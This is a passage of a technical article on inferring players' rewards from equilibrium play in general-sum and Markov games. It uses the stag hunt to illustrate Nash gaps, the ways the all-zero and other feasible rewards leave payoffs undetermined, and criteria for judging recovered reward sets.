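# Inferring rewards in general-sum games with an equilibrium as the target

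## What is being inferred when several players are observed?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour. An observer watches an agent, assumes that it pursues its rewards as well as it can, and looks for rewards that would make its behaviour optimal. When several agents have different rewards and each one's results depend on what the others do, as with firms in a market, no agent has a best course of action that holds regardless of the others. The usual replacement for optimality is equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The observer then looks for rewards under which the observed play is an equilibrium. Someone who wants to build agents to take the players' place looks for policies, or rules for choosing actions, that form an equilibrium.

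### Two hunters

A game has a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every strategy profile, which is a combination of one strategy per player. The stag hunt, which grew out of a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, is a small example. In the version in *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001), two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0. In the table, the first number is hunter 1's payoff.

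| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunter 1: hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others are doing. Against a stag hunter the best response is stag (4 beats 3), and against a hare hunter it is hare (3 beats 0). A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. If uᵢ is player i's payoff, σ the profile and σ₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone except i, the condition is

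uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy σᵢ′.

Both hunting stag satisfies it, and so does both hunting hare. One of each does not, because either hunter would gain by switching.

In a third equilibrium, the hunters randomise. A strategy that assigns probabilities to the basic choices is a mixed strategy, and its payoff is an expected value. If hunter 2 hunts stag with probability p, hunter 1 expects 4p from stag and 3 from hare. These are equal when p = 3/4, so any mixture is then a best response for hunter 1. If hunter 1 also hunts stag with probability 3/4, hunter 2 is indifferent too, and neither gains by changing strategy. Each hunter then expects 3, the same as from always hunting hare.

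Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and basic strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. He also remarked that all equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game give the players the same expectations, but that this need not hold in other games. The hunters, for example, get 4 each in one equilibrium and 3 each in the other two. The equilibrium condition also does not determine which equilibrium they will play. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so hunts hare. Skyrms argued that mutual benefit favours stag and personal risk favours hare, so the hunters need some trust to reach the better equilibrium.

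A general-sum game places no restriction on how the players' payoffs are related, so their interests may partly agree and partly conflict, as in the stag hunt. Two special cases are zero-sum games, where the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, and common-reward games, where all players receive the same payoff.

### Play over time

Most behaviour worth inferring from is a sequence of choices, each of which changes the situation for the next. The standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process, in which the agent sees a state, acts, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) points out that this model can include other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Markov games, which Shapley introduced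 in 1953 as stochastic games, remove that limit. In each state s, all players act at once. Their joint action a determines a reward Rᵢ(s, a) for each player i, and the next state s′ follows with probability P(s′ | s, a). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, and can also be read as the probability that the game continues for another round.

A player's policy πᵢ gives the probability of each of its actions in each state, and a policy profile π collects one policy per player. Two functions measure how well player i does. The value function is the discounted total that i expects from state s onward if everyone follows π:

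Vᵢ(s; π) = expected value of Rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γRᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²Rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s.

The Q-function is the same total when the players first take some particular joint action a and follow π only afterwards:

Qᵢ(s, a; π) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′; π), summing over next states s′.

If the hunters meet every day, their game becomes a Markov game with a single state. With γ = 0.9, each hunter has a value of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 if both always hunt stag, and 30 if both always hunt hare. A hunter who takes a hare today while the partner hunts stag, and goes back to stag tomorrow, gets 3 + 0.9 × 40 = 39, one less than from always hunting stag. With more states, an action with a low immediate reward may still be worth taking for the state it leads to. An observer therefore cannot infer rewards directly from choices. The choices reveal an ordering of Q-values, which depend on future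 states as well as immediate rewards.

The equilibrium condition carries over with values in place of payoffs. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) requires that in every state no player can raise its value by changing its own policy alone. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker condition, that no player can raise its expected total reward from the distribution of starting states in this way. The two definitions differ over states that play never reaches. A player loses nothing by having a poor plan for such a state, and a recording of play contains no evidence about that plan.

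### From rewards to behaviour, and back

The forward problem of game theory is to find an equilibrium from the rewards, and the hunters' game has three. The inverse problem is to infer rewards from behaviour. Goktas and colleagues describe its input as an inverse game, which is a game without the payoff functions, together with an observed strategy profile. A solution is any set of payoffs that makes the profile a Nash equilibrium.

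The observer seldom sees the strategy profile itself. A strategy is a full plan, with probabilities, but a camera or a sales ledger records only the actions that the plan produced. One morning's hunt yields one joint action, and it takes many mornings to tell a hunter who mixes stag and hare three to one from a hunter who always goes for stag. Sometimes the record is coarser still, such as the village's total catch with no note of who hunted what.

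The single-agent problem assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, but it is unclear what that would mean for two hunters. Suppose the observer sees both of them hunting hare, day after day, and treats the pair as one decision maker who maximises the sum of their rewards. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, 2010) makes an assumption of this kind about traffic signals under a central controller. In the hunters' case, the observer would wrongly conclude that two hares are together worth at least as much as a shared stag, when the true totals are 6 for the hares and 8 for the stag.

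The observer might instead study each hunter separately, treating the partner as part of the environment. The observer would then conclude that the hunter prefers hare to stag, and would predict hare even when the partner hunts stag. This is also wrong. The equilibrium assumption supports a narrower inference, that when the partner hunts hare, the hunter's payoff from hare is at least as high as from stag. With the true payoffs, this inequality is 3 ≥ 0.

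In the mixed equilibrium, each hunter chooses stag at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between stag and hare. If hunter 1 chooses stag three times in four, that ratio therefore carries information about hunter 2's payoffs. Someone watching a lone agent choose stag at the same rate might take it as a sign of how much that agent likes stag.

Single-agent methods are still useful here. If the other players' strategies are held fixed, each player faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem, as Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) note of competing firms in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*. Equilibrium is then a set of optimality conditions, one per player, each taking the others' strategies as given. However, the single-agent view doesn't account for how those strategies may change when the rewards change.

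The new premise is also more demanding than the old one. Bajari, Benkard and Levin (2007), in *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition*, assume both that players have correct beliefs about their environment and one another's behaviour, and that they maximise their payoffs given those beliefs. Real hunters can maximise given their beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. Suppose one hunter goes for the stag, wrongly expecting the other to join, and the other takes a hare. An observer who assumes equilibrium play must infer that the first hunter values hunting the stag alone at least as much as taking a hare, when the payoffs are in fact 0 and 3. The observer has mistaken the hunter's wrong expectation for a preference. Economists have extended their models to firms with biased beliefs for this sort of reason, though an observer must then infer beliefs as well as rewards.

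### The all-zero reward

Even when the premise holds, a reward can satisfy it and carry no information about the players. If every payoff in the hunters' table is zero, neither hunter could have gained by switching, whatever the two of them did, because the comparison is always 0 ≥ 0. Every profile is then an equilibrium, so the all-zero reward explains any behaviour. Goktas and colleagues point out that the same is true of any game whose payoffs are constant across strategies.

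This difficulty already arises with a single agent, since any behaviour is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. Two kinds of remedy are common. One considers all possible rewards and chooses among those that fit by a further criterion. Natarajan and colleagues, for example, search for rewards that make the best action beat the second-best by as much as possible, with a cap and a penalty on the size of the rewards. The other fixes the form of the payoffs in advance and leaves only some parameters unknown. Suppose an observer knows that a share in a stag is worth 4 and that hunting a stag alone is worth 0, but doesn't know the worth x of a hare. Seeing the players hunt a stag together tells the observer that x is at most 4. This still leaves a range of values for x, and the range of rewards that fit is much larger when less is known in advance.

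### Explaining, predicting, acting

How much the leftover range matters depends on what the observer wants. One aim is explanation, where the observer wants to know the rewards themselves. An economist may want to know what it costs a firm to enter a market, a figure that policy debates depend on but that appears in no public record. For this purpose x ≤ 4 is a partial answer, and the observer needs other evidence to narrow the range.

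Prediction means working out what the players would do if circumstances changed. Suppose hares become worth 2 more. An observer who had settled on x = 1 expects a hare now to be worth 3 and the joint stag hunt to survive. But the true value is x = 3, so a hare is now worth 5, hunting hare is better whatever the partner does, and stag hunting ends. Both values explained the original behaviour equally well. Even knowing the rewards exactly would not always be enough. If hares had gained only 0.5, joint stag hunting and joint hare hunting would both remain equilibria, and a forecast would need a further assumption about which one the hunters play. Goktas and colleagues include such a choice in their output, which they call a simulacrum. It consists of a set of payoff parameters and an equilibrium that reproduces the observed histories on average. A simulacrum can both explain and predict behaviour,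 but its equilibrium need not be the one the players were using, since different equilibria can generate the same histories.

The third possible aim is a set of policies to deploy, and for this the observer may not need rewards at all. Imitation learning, which means learning a policy from demonstrations with or without inferring a reward, could copy the rule "hunt stag" for two machines to follow. If the copied policies are meant to be in equilibrium, the test is the Nash gap, which measures how much any one player could gain by deviating from them. Natarajan and colleagues inferred rewards for a different purpose. They wanted a traffic controller that would do better than the hand-written rules it learned from, and this aim did not involve equilibrium.

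### Origins

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the single-agent problem its modern form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Control theorists had already studied related problems. Ng and Russell posed it for Markov decision processes, intending it to be used to acquire skilled behaviour from an expert and to find out what a natural system is optimising. They characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and identified the size of that set as a key issue.

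The 2010 paper by Natarajan and colleagues extended the problem to several agents. Its test case had four road junctions, each with 81 traffic states, four signal settings, and about 15,000 recorded state-action pairs. The learned controller agreed with the expert rules more often as the number of examples grew to about 8,000. Beyond that, it departed from the rules, which the authors attributed to its having improved on the expert.

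Economists had by then been inferring payoffs from equilibrium play for two decades, with little contact between the fields. In the early 1990s Bresnahan and Reiss, and separately Berry, used the number and kind of firms in a market to infer aspects of their profits. Those models were essentially static. Work on decisions over time started from Rust's 1987 study of a single decision maker, such as one choosing when to replace an ageing machine. Rust solved the decision problem afresh for each candidate set of parameters. Doing the same for a game would mean computing equilibria repeatedly, which Bajari and colleagues considered infeasible for realistic industries. They instead extended a shortcut that Hotz and Miller published in 1993. Their method first estimates from the data how each firm acts in each state, then searches for payoff parameters that make those estimated policies mutual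 best responses, penalising violations of the best-response inequalities. It never computes an equilibrium, and it works for games with many equilibria provided the data come from only one of them. More recent work on what can be inferred from such data includes *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), which covers dynamic games in which each firm may have its own discount factor.

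A few years after 2010, machine learning researchers began to assume that players were in equilibrium instead of directed by a central controller. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) started with the zero-sum case. It used Bayesian methods to infer rewards and assumed that the observer sees both players' complete policies. It ends with a warning that general-sum games would be harder because their equilibria can differ in value, and that the observer's assumption about how players select among them will affect the inferred rewards. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, then split the two-player general-sum case into five problems, most of them defined by the kind of equilibrium the players are in. The observer has to know which kind it is or be able to estimate it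 accurately.

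## When does a learned profile count as an approximate equilibrium?

Policies learned from a finite record are seldom an exact equilibrium. Suppose two machines learn from hunters who always hunt stag, and each machine ends up hunting stag with probability 0.9. Either machine would do better to hunt stag every time, so the pair is not in equilibrium, but neither has much to gain. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy:

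uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − ε for every player i and every alternative strategy σᵢ′.

With ε = 0 this is the ordinary Nash condition. The Nash gap is the smallest ε for which a profile passes. In a Markov game, if Vᵢ(π) is player i's value averaged over the possible starting states, the gap is

NashGap(π) = maxᵢ [ max Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ], where the inner maximum runs over all policies πᵢ′ open to player i.

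The inner maximum is the most player i could earn while the others keep their policies, and the outer maximum selects the player with the most to gain. The gap is never negative because a player can always keep its current policy, for a gain of zero.

### Computing the gap

To find what player i could gain, fix the policies of all the others and average over their actions. This gives player i a reward and a set of transition probabilities that depend only on the state and its own action:

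R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Both sums run over the others' joint actions a₋ᵢ. The result is an ordinary single-agent decision problem. We solve it, subtract what player i earns under the profile from the optimal value, and repeat for each player.

If each of the two machines hunts stag with probability 0.9, hunting stag earns an expected 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and hunting hare earns 3. The best response is to hunt stag every time. The machine's own mixture earns 0.9 × 3.6 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.54, so the Nash gap is 3.6 − 3.54 = 0.06 and the pair is a 0.06-Nash equilibrium.

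Checking a profile this way requires solving one single-agent problem per player. Finding an equilibrium is much harder, and Freihaut and Ramponi describe it as computationally intractable in general-sum Markov games. In large games, even the single-agent problems may be too big to solve exactly, in which case an evaluator has to train a deviating player instead. The gain from any profitable deviation found is then a lower bound on the gap, but finding none may just mean that the search was poor.

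A gap means little without the scale of the rewards. If the hunters counted their payoffs in units a hundred times smaller, the same behaviour would have a gap of 6. Repeating the game also raises the gap. If the machines meet every day with γ = 0.9, one of them can gain 0.06 every day, for a discounted total of 0.6. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) normalise the rewards so that no gap can exceed 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.9.

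Some tolerance is useful for observed play as well. Suppose one hunter always hunts stag, while the other hunts stag but takes a hare on one morning in 100. A player in exact equilibrium mixes only between actions that earn it the same, so an observer who assumes exact equilibrium must conclude that a hare is worth exactly 4 to the second hunter. If that hunter had never taken a hare, any value up to 4 would have fitted. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, use an example of this kind to show how abruptly the set of possible payoffs can change with a tiny change in behaviour. A tolerance of 0.01 makes this change less abrupt. With the true value of 3, taking the occasional hare lowers the hunter's average payoff by 0.01 × (4 − 3) = 0.01, which is within the tolerance, so the true payoffs fit again.

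### Which players, and from which states?

Goktas and colleagues measure the gap by the sum of the players' possible gains, which they call exploitability, rather than by the largest gain. For the two machines, the sum is 0.12. With n players, the sum lies between the largest gain and n times the largest gain, so both measures are zero for exactly the same profiles. A bound of ε on the sum is stronger than the same bound on the largest gain.

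The other difference is where play starts. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr measure gains from the distribution of starting states. A gap has to cover every state to match Freihaut and Ramponi's stricter condition. *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?* (2023) uses the worst state. Its games have one maximising and one minimising player, so it measures the distance between what each could secure by deviating, which equals the sum of their two gains.

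These choices can give very different numbers. Suppose the hunters both hunt stag every day, but would move permanently to a second valley with the same payoffs if they ever both hunted hare on the same day. In that valley, hunter 1's policy is to hunt stag and hunter 2's is to hunt hare. Neither hunter can cause the move alone, so the gap from the start is 0. In the second valley, however, hunter 1 would get nothing each day instead of the 3 from hunting hare, so with γ = 0.9 the gap from there is 30.

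A player's gap from the start is the average of its gaps in the separate states, weighted by how likely play is to begin in each, because a single best response can be optimal from every state at once. If play began in the second valley one time in ten, the hunters' gap would be 3. When play has a nonzero chance of beginning in each state, the same profiles are exact equilibria under both conditions. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) note in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* that for single agents, too, optimality from every state is stronger than the standard definition, though common in work on inferring rewards.

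### Comparison with the demonstrators

Most work on imitating a single agent measures something else, namely how much worse the learner does than the demonstrator. With several players this becomes the value gap. If πᴱ is the demonstrated profile,

ValueGap(π) = maxᵢ [ Vᵢ(πᴱ) − Vᵢ(π) ].

With one agent and an optimal demonstrator, the value gap equals the Nash gap, because the most the learner could gain by changing its policy is what it loses relative to the demonstrator. With several players the two can differ, because the value gap measures the effect of replacing every player's policy at once, whereas the Nash gap measures the most one player could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

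If the demonstrators hunt stag and the machines learn to hunt hare, the Nash gap is 0, but each machine gets 3 where the demonstrators got 4, so the value gap is 1. The reverse can happen in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If two machines observed mutual defection but learned to cooperate, each would get 2 more than the demonstrators did, but either could gain 1 by defecting.

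| Learned profile | Demonstrated profile | Value gap | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag with probability 0.9 | Both hunt stag | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Both hunt hare | Both hunt stag | 1 | 0 |
| Both cooperate | Both defect | −2 | 1 |

The Nash gap can even shrink as the machines move away from the demonstrators' behaviour. If they hunt stag with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, the Nash gap falls from 0.06 to 0.04, while the value gap rises from 0.46 to 0.84. This change moves them towards the mixed equilibrium, in which each machine hunts stag with probability 3/4 and has an expected payoff of only 3.

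*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an app that recommends routes to drivers to explain when each measure matters. If the drivers always follow the app's advice, a value gap of zero means that every driver does at least as well as under the previous version of the app. If they are free to take another route, the relevant measure is how much a driver could gain by ignoring the advice. The equilibrium here is a correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions in which no player can gain by departing from its recommended action.

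They split a player's gain from a deviation into three parts:

- what the deviation earns against the learned partners, minus what it would earn against the demonstrators;
- what the deviation would have gained against the demonstrators;
- what the player loses because everyone follows the learned profile instead of the demonstrated one.

The machine that switches from its 0.9 mixture to hunting stag every time earns 3.6 against its actual partner but would earn 4 against a demonstrator, so the first part is −0.4. The second is 0, since a demonstrator already hunts stag every time, and the third is 4 − 3.54 = 0.46. The three parts add up to the gap of 0.06. For the machine that defects on a cooperative partner, the parts are 3, 0 and −2, which add up to 1.

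Only the last part involves the value gap. The middle part cannot be positive because the demonstrators are in equilibrium. The first part depends on how the learned partners treat a deviator compared with how the demonstrators would have treated one, and a record of play without deviations may contain no evidence about that.

Demonstrators may be only approximately in equilibrium. Tang and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the demonstrators' largest possible gain from deviating from the learner's, and call the result the regret gap. If the demonstrators had hunted stag with probability 0.9 and the machines copied them perfectly, the regret gap would be 0, but the Nash gap would still be 0.06.

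A Nash gap of zero also guarantees only that no player can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. A machine in the hare equilibrium loses by switching to stag alone, but if its partner responded by switching too, both would get 4. For settings where the other players adapt, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) uses Stackelberg sub-optimality, which measures how much a player could gain by committing to a different policy first and letting the other respond.

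### An equilibrium under which rewards?

The Nash gap depends on both the profile and the rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi write E(π, R) for the gap of profile π under rewards R. This notation helps separate three claims that are easy to confuse. Let πᴱ be the observed profile, π̂ the learned profile, R̂ the inferred rewards and R the true rewards.

| Claim | Condition |
|---|---|
| The observed profile is an equilibrium under the inferred rewards | E(πᴱ, R̂) = 0 |
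| The learned profile is an equilibrium under the inferred rewards | E(π̂, R̂) = 0 |
| The learned profile is an equilibrium under the true rewards | E(π̂, R) = 0 |

An observer who knows the policies and the transition probabilities can check whether a profile is an approximate equilibrium under the inferred rewards. Anyone who deploys the learned policies cares more about whether they form an approximate equilibrium under the true rewards, but the observer can't check this because those rewards are unknown. Experimenters therefore test their methods on games whose rewards they wrote themselves.

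Suppose the observer sees both hunters hunt stag and infers an all-zero reward. Both claims about the inferred rewards then hold for any profile the learner produces. The learner might produce the profile where hunter 1 hunts stag and hunter 2 hunts hare. Under the true payoffs, hunter 1 gets 0 but could get 3 by switching to hare, so the Nash gap is 3, the largest possible in this game.

Ruling out constant rewards doesn't help much. Freihaut and Ramponi give an example in which each hunter gets 2 from a joint stag hunt. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets −1 and the one who hunts hare gets 2. If both hunt hare, each gets −10. Under these rewards the observed stag hunt is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to hare would still get 2. But one hunter on stag and one on hare is also an equilibrium, because the hare hunter wouldn't gain by switching and the stag hunter would drop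 from −1 to −10. A learner could solve this game exactly and still return a profile with a gap of 3 under the true payoffs.

In a game played over time, the harm from an error in the inferred rewards can last. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a game where two players each make only one choice that matters. If their actions match, they go to a state that gives each of them a reward of 1 at every step forever. Otherwise, they go to one that gives them 0 forever. Freihaut and Ramponi then find rewards that explain the observed matching choice but also make both kinds of mismatch equilibria. A learner that picks at random among the three equilibria of the inferred game has an expected Nash gap of at least 2/(3(1 − γ)) under the true rewards, or about 6.7 when γ = 0.9.

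The learned profile can be an equilibrium under the true rewards even when the inferred rewards are wrong. If the observer of the stag hunt concludes that a hare is worth 5, the observed play is not an equilibrium under the inferred rewards, and the learner would hunt hare instead. Both players hunting hare is also an equilibrium under the true payoffs.

*Computational Rationalization* (2013) points out that, once trivial rewards are excluded, sometimes no reward makes the observed profile an exact equilibrium, because the players may be imperfect or the model of their world only approximate. Suppose that day after day hunter 1 hunts stag alone while hunter 2 takes a hare. The observer again knows every payoff except the worth x of a hare, and assumes that x is the same for both. Hunter 1's behaviour requires x ≤ 0, and hunter 2's requires x ≥ 4. The best compromise is x = 2, where each hunter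 could still gain 2 by switching. The observed profile is then only a 2-Nash equilibrium under the inferred rewards, which is a weak explanation because the game's payoffs run from 0 to 4.

### Judging a whole set of rewards

Zhao and colleagues call learning one feasible reward trivial, since the all-zero reward always fits. They aim to recover the whole feasible reward set, which is every reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal. For several players, it is every reward under which the observed profile is an equilibrium. An observer with limited data can only estimate this set, and needs a way to measure how good the estimate is.

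Freihaut and Ramponi propose a criterion with two sides. Let F be the true feasible set and F̂ the recovered one. With probability at least 1 − δ, both of these must hold:

- For every R in F there is an R̂ in F̂ such that every equilibrium π̂ of R̂ has E(π̂, R) ≤ ε.
- For every R̂ in F̂ there is an R in F such that every equilibrium π̂ of R̂ has E(π̂, R) ≤ ε.

Both conditions cover every equilibrium of the recovered game, because nothing determines which one a learner will later settle on.

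Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar criterion for single agents and compare its two conditions to recall and precision. Recall means that the recovered set leaves out no possible true reward. An observer could satisfy this alone by returning every reward function, so precision also requires everything in the recovered set to be close to some possible true reward. Precision alone is not enough either, because an observer could satisfy it by returning only the all-zero reward, which is feasible. One hunter on stag and one on hare is an equilibrium under that reward but not under the hunters' true payoffs, so the recall condition fails for the true payoffs.

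However, the precision side of Freihaut and Ramponi's criterion rules nothing out unless the definition also fixes a minimum scale for the rewards. Their feasible set includes constant rewards, under which every profile has a Nash gap of zero, so a constant R meets the condition for any R̂ the observer returns. Excluding constant rewards would not fix this, because shrinking any feasible reward towards zero keeps it feasible and makes every gap arbitrarily small.

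Barbara and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing payoffs directly. They restrict payoffs to between −1 and 1 and take the distance between two payoff tables to be the largest difference in any entry. They then compare the returned set of tables with the feasible set using the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any table in either set lies from the nearest table in the other. Suppose the observer sees both hunters always hunting stag. Returning only the all-zero table gives a distance of 1, because some feasible tables have an entry of 1. Returning every table also gives a distance of 1, because this includes a table that gives a hunter −1 from the joint stag hunt and 1 from switching to hare, and the nearest feasible table has 0 in both places.

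A perfect score on this measure doesn't guarantee that a learned profile is an equilibrium under the true rewards. In a one-shot game, if the observer chose payoffs within ε of the true ones in every entry, any equilibrium of the chosen game would be a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the true one. But the observer can choose payoffs far from the true ones even when the two sets are close or identical. Barbara and colleagues therefore treat choosing a payoff table as a separate, later step, and warn that equilibria computed from inferred payoffs may perform arbitrarily badly in the original game.

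### Two meanings of "generalized"

All these tests assume that players respond exactly and can choose any of their strategies. Work on "generalized" equilibria relaxes one of these assumptions. The word can refer to soft response, where each player chooses better actions more often, but not always, given how the others play, or to shared constraints, where one player's choices limit what the others may do.

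## Which rewards make the observed play an equilibrium?

If an observer knows the players' strategies, the rewards that make them a Nash equilibrium are the solutions of a system of linear inequalities. In a one-shot game, what player i gets from the observed profile σ is an average of the entries in its payoff table, weighted by known probabilities, and the same is true of what it would get from a deviation. The observer only has to check deviations to a single action, since a mixed deviation earns an average of what its actions earn. That leaves one inequality for each player i and each action aᵢ′:

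Σ σ(a) uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ σ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)

The left side sums over all joint actions a, and the right side over the others' joint actions a₋ᵢ. The feasible reward set contains every collection of payoff tables that satisfies all these inequalities. The inequalities hold exactly when all the actions a player uses earn it the same amount and no unused action earns it more.

The set contains the all-zero reward and every positive multiple of any reward table in it. A table also stays in the set if the observer adds to a player's payoffs any amount that depends only on the other players' actions, because this changes both sides of each inequality equally.

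### What a joint stag hunt rules out

Suppose both hunters always hunt stag. Writing hunter 1's action first, the inequalities are

u₁(stag, stag) ≥ u₁(hare, stag) and u₂(stag, stag) ≥ u₂(stag, hare).

These inequalities involve only four of the game's eight payoffs. They compare hunting stag with hunting hare for a hunter whose partner hunts stag. A hunter's payoffs when the partner hunts hare can be any numbers.

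Freihaut and Ramponi use two feasible games to show how much this matters. In one, described in the previous section, a joint hare hunt is a disaster. In the other, stag is the better choice whatever the partner does.

| Hunter 1, hunter 2 | True game | Stag always better | Joint hare hunt a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
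| Hare, hare | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Equilibria | Both stag, both hare, and one mixed | Both stag | Every profile in which at least one hunter always hunts stag |

All three games explain the joint stag hunt perfectly. But the hunters risk getting stuck hunting hare only in the true game, and that risk is the main reason the stag hunt is interesting.

The unconstrained share of the payoffs grows quickly with the number of players. If ten hunters each choose between stag and hare, each hunter has a table of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 payoffs. If all ten are always observed hunting stag, the equilibrium condition constrains two entries in each table and leaves 1,022 free.

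A mixed equilibrium gives a different kind of information. If each hunter hunts stag with probability 3/4, hunter 1's two actions must earn the same:

¾ u₁(stag, stag) + ¼ u₁(stag, hare) = ¾ u₁(hare, stag) + ¼ u₁(hare, hare).

This equation still holds if all four of hunter 1's payoffs change sign. With the signs reversed, a hunter whose partner hunts stag gets −4 from stag and −3 from hare, and one whose partner hunts hare gets 0 from stag and −3 from hare. Each hunter would then want to do the opposite of the other. An observer of the exact mixed equilibrium therefore can't tell whether the hunters want to make the same choice or opposite choices.

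### The explicit form in Markov games

Rewards also enter linearly when play continues over time. If the observer knows the policies and the transition probabilities, each value is a sum of rewards weighted by how often play reaches them, with later visits discounted. Freihaut and Ramponi extend a two-player condition from Lin, Adams and Beling to any number of players. In every state, a player must not gain by taking a different action once and then going back to its policy:

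Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ; π) ≤ Vᵢ(s; π), with equality for every action aᵢ that player i uses in s.

If each player uses a single action in each state, this condition leads to a formula for the rewards themselves. A reward is feasible if and only if, for each player i, it has the form

Rᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) − Dᵢ(s, a).

Here Vᵢ can be any function of the state, and Dᵢ depends on who departs from the observed actions:

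- If nobody departs, Dᵢ is 0.
- If only player i departs, Dᵢ is 0 or more.
- If any other player departs, Dᵢ can be any number.

The formula printed in Freihaut and Ramponi omits the last case and sets the term to 0 whenever another player departs. For hunters who meet every day, hunter 1 would then get 4 from either action when hunter 2 hunts hare. This would exclude the true payoffs of 0 and 3, and it conflicts with their stag hunt example, where these payoffs are free. The form given here follows directly from the inequalities.

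Dᵢ is the advantage of an action (its Q-value minus the value of the state) with the sign reversed, so it measures what the player loses by the departure. With γ = 0.9, the hunters' value from always hunting stag is 40, so the reward for a joint stag hunt is 40 − 0.9 × 40 = 4. A hunter who takes a hare while the partner hunts stag loses 1, so the reward for taking the hare is 4 − 1 = 3. The record shows that this loss isn't negative, but not how large it is.

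The other two terms involve the value function, and they show that an observer can't tell when a player receives its rewards. Suppose the hunters walk from camp to a forest one day, hunt a stag there together the next, and return to camp to start again. One explanation is that the walk is worth 0 and the stag 4. Subtracting 4 from every payoff in the forest and adding 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to every action that takes the hunters there makes the walk worth 3.6 and the stag 0. Valued from camp, each round trip is worth 3.6 in both versions, and every comparison between actions stays the same.

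For any function Vᵢ of the state, a player who receives Vᵢ(s) − γVᵢ(s′) at each step gets a discounted total of Vᵢ(s₀) whatever anyone does, because each later value is added once and subtracted once. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets this part of the reward as reward shaping, a standard technique in which designers add such terms to speed up learning without changing which policies are best.

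That paper has a similar formula for players who share one reward, but it assumes that their joint policy is optimal, which is a stronger premise than equilibrium. If hunting stag together is optimal for two hunters who share a reward, every other outcome, including hunting hare together, must be worth no more to them. The loss is then 0 or more for every joint action they don't use, and no payoff is completely free. Nash equilibrium leaves some payoffs free because it only rules out gains from one player deviating at a time.

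### Requiring every equilibrium to fit

Freihaut and Ramponi also propose a stricter feasible set. A reward belongs to this set only if every equilibrium of the true game, not just the one the players used, is also an equilibrium under that reward.

For the hunters, this removes almost all of the freedom. Let d be the amount by which hunter 1 prefers stag to hare when hunter 2 hunts stag. The joint stag hunt requires d ≥ 0. The joint hare hunt requires hare to be at least as good as stag when hunter 2 hunts hare, which excludes both of the alternative games in the table. The mixed equilibrium then requires that preference for hare to be exactly 3d. If hunter 2 hunts stag with probability q, stag therefore beats hare by

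qd − (1 − q)3d = d(4q − 3).

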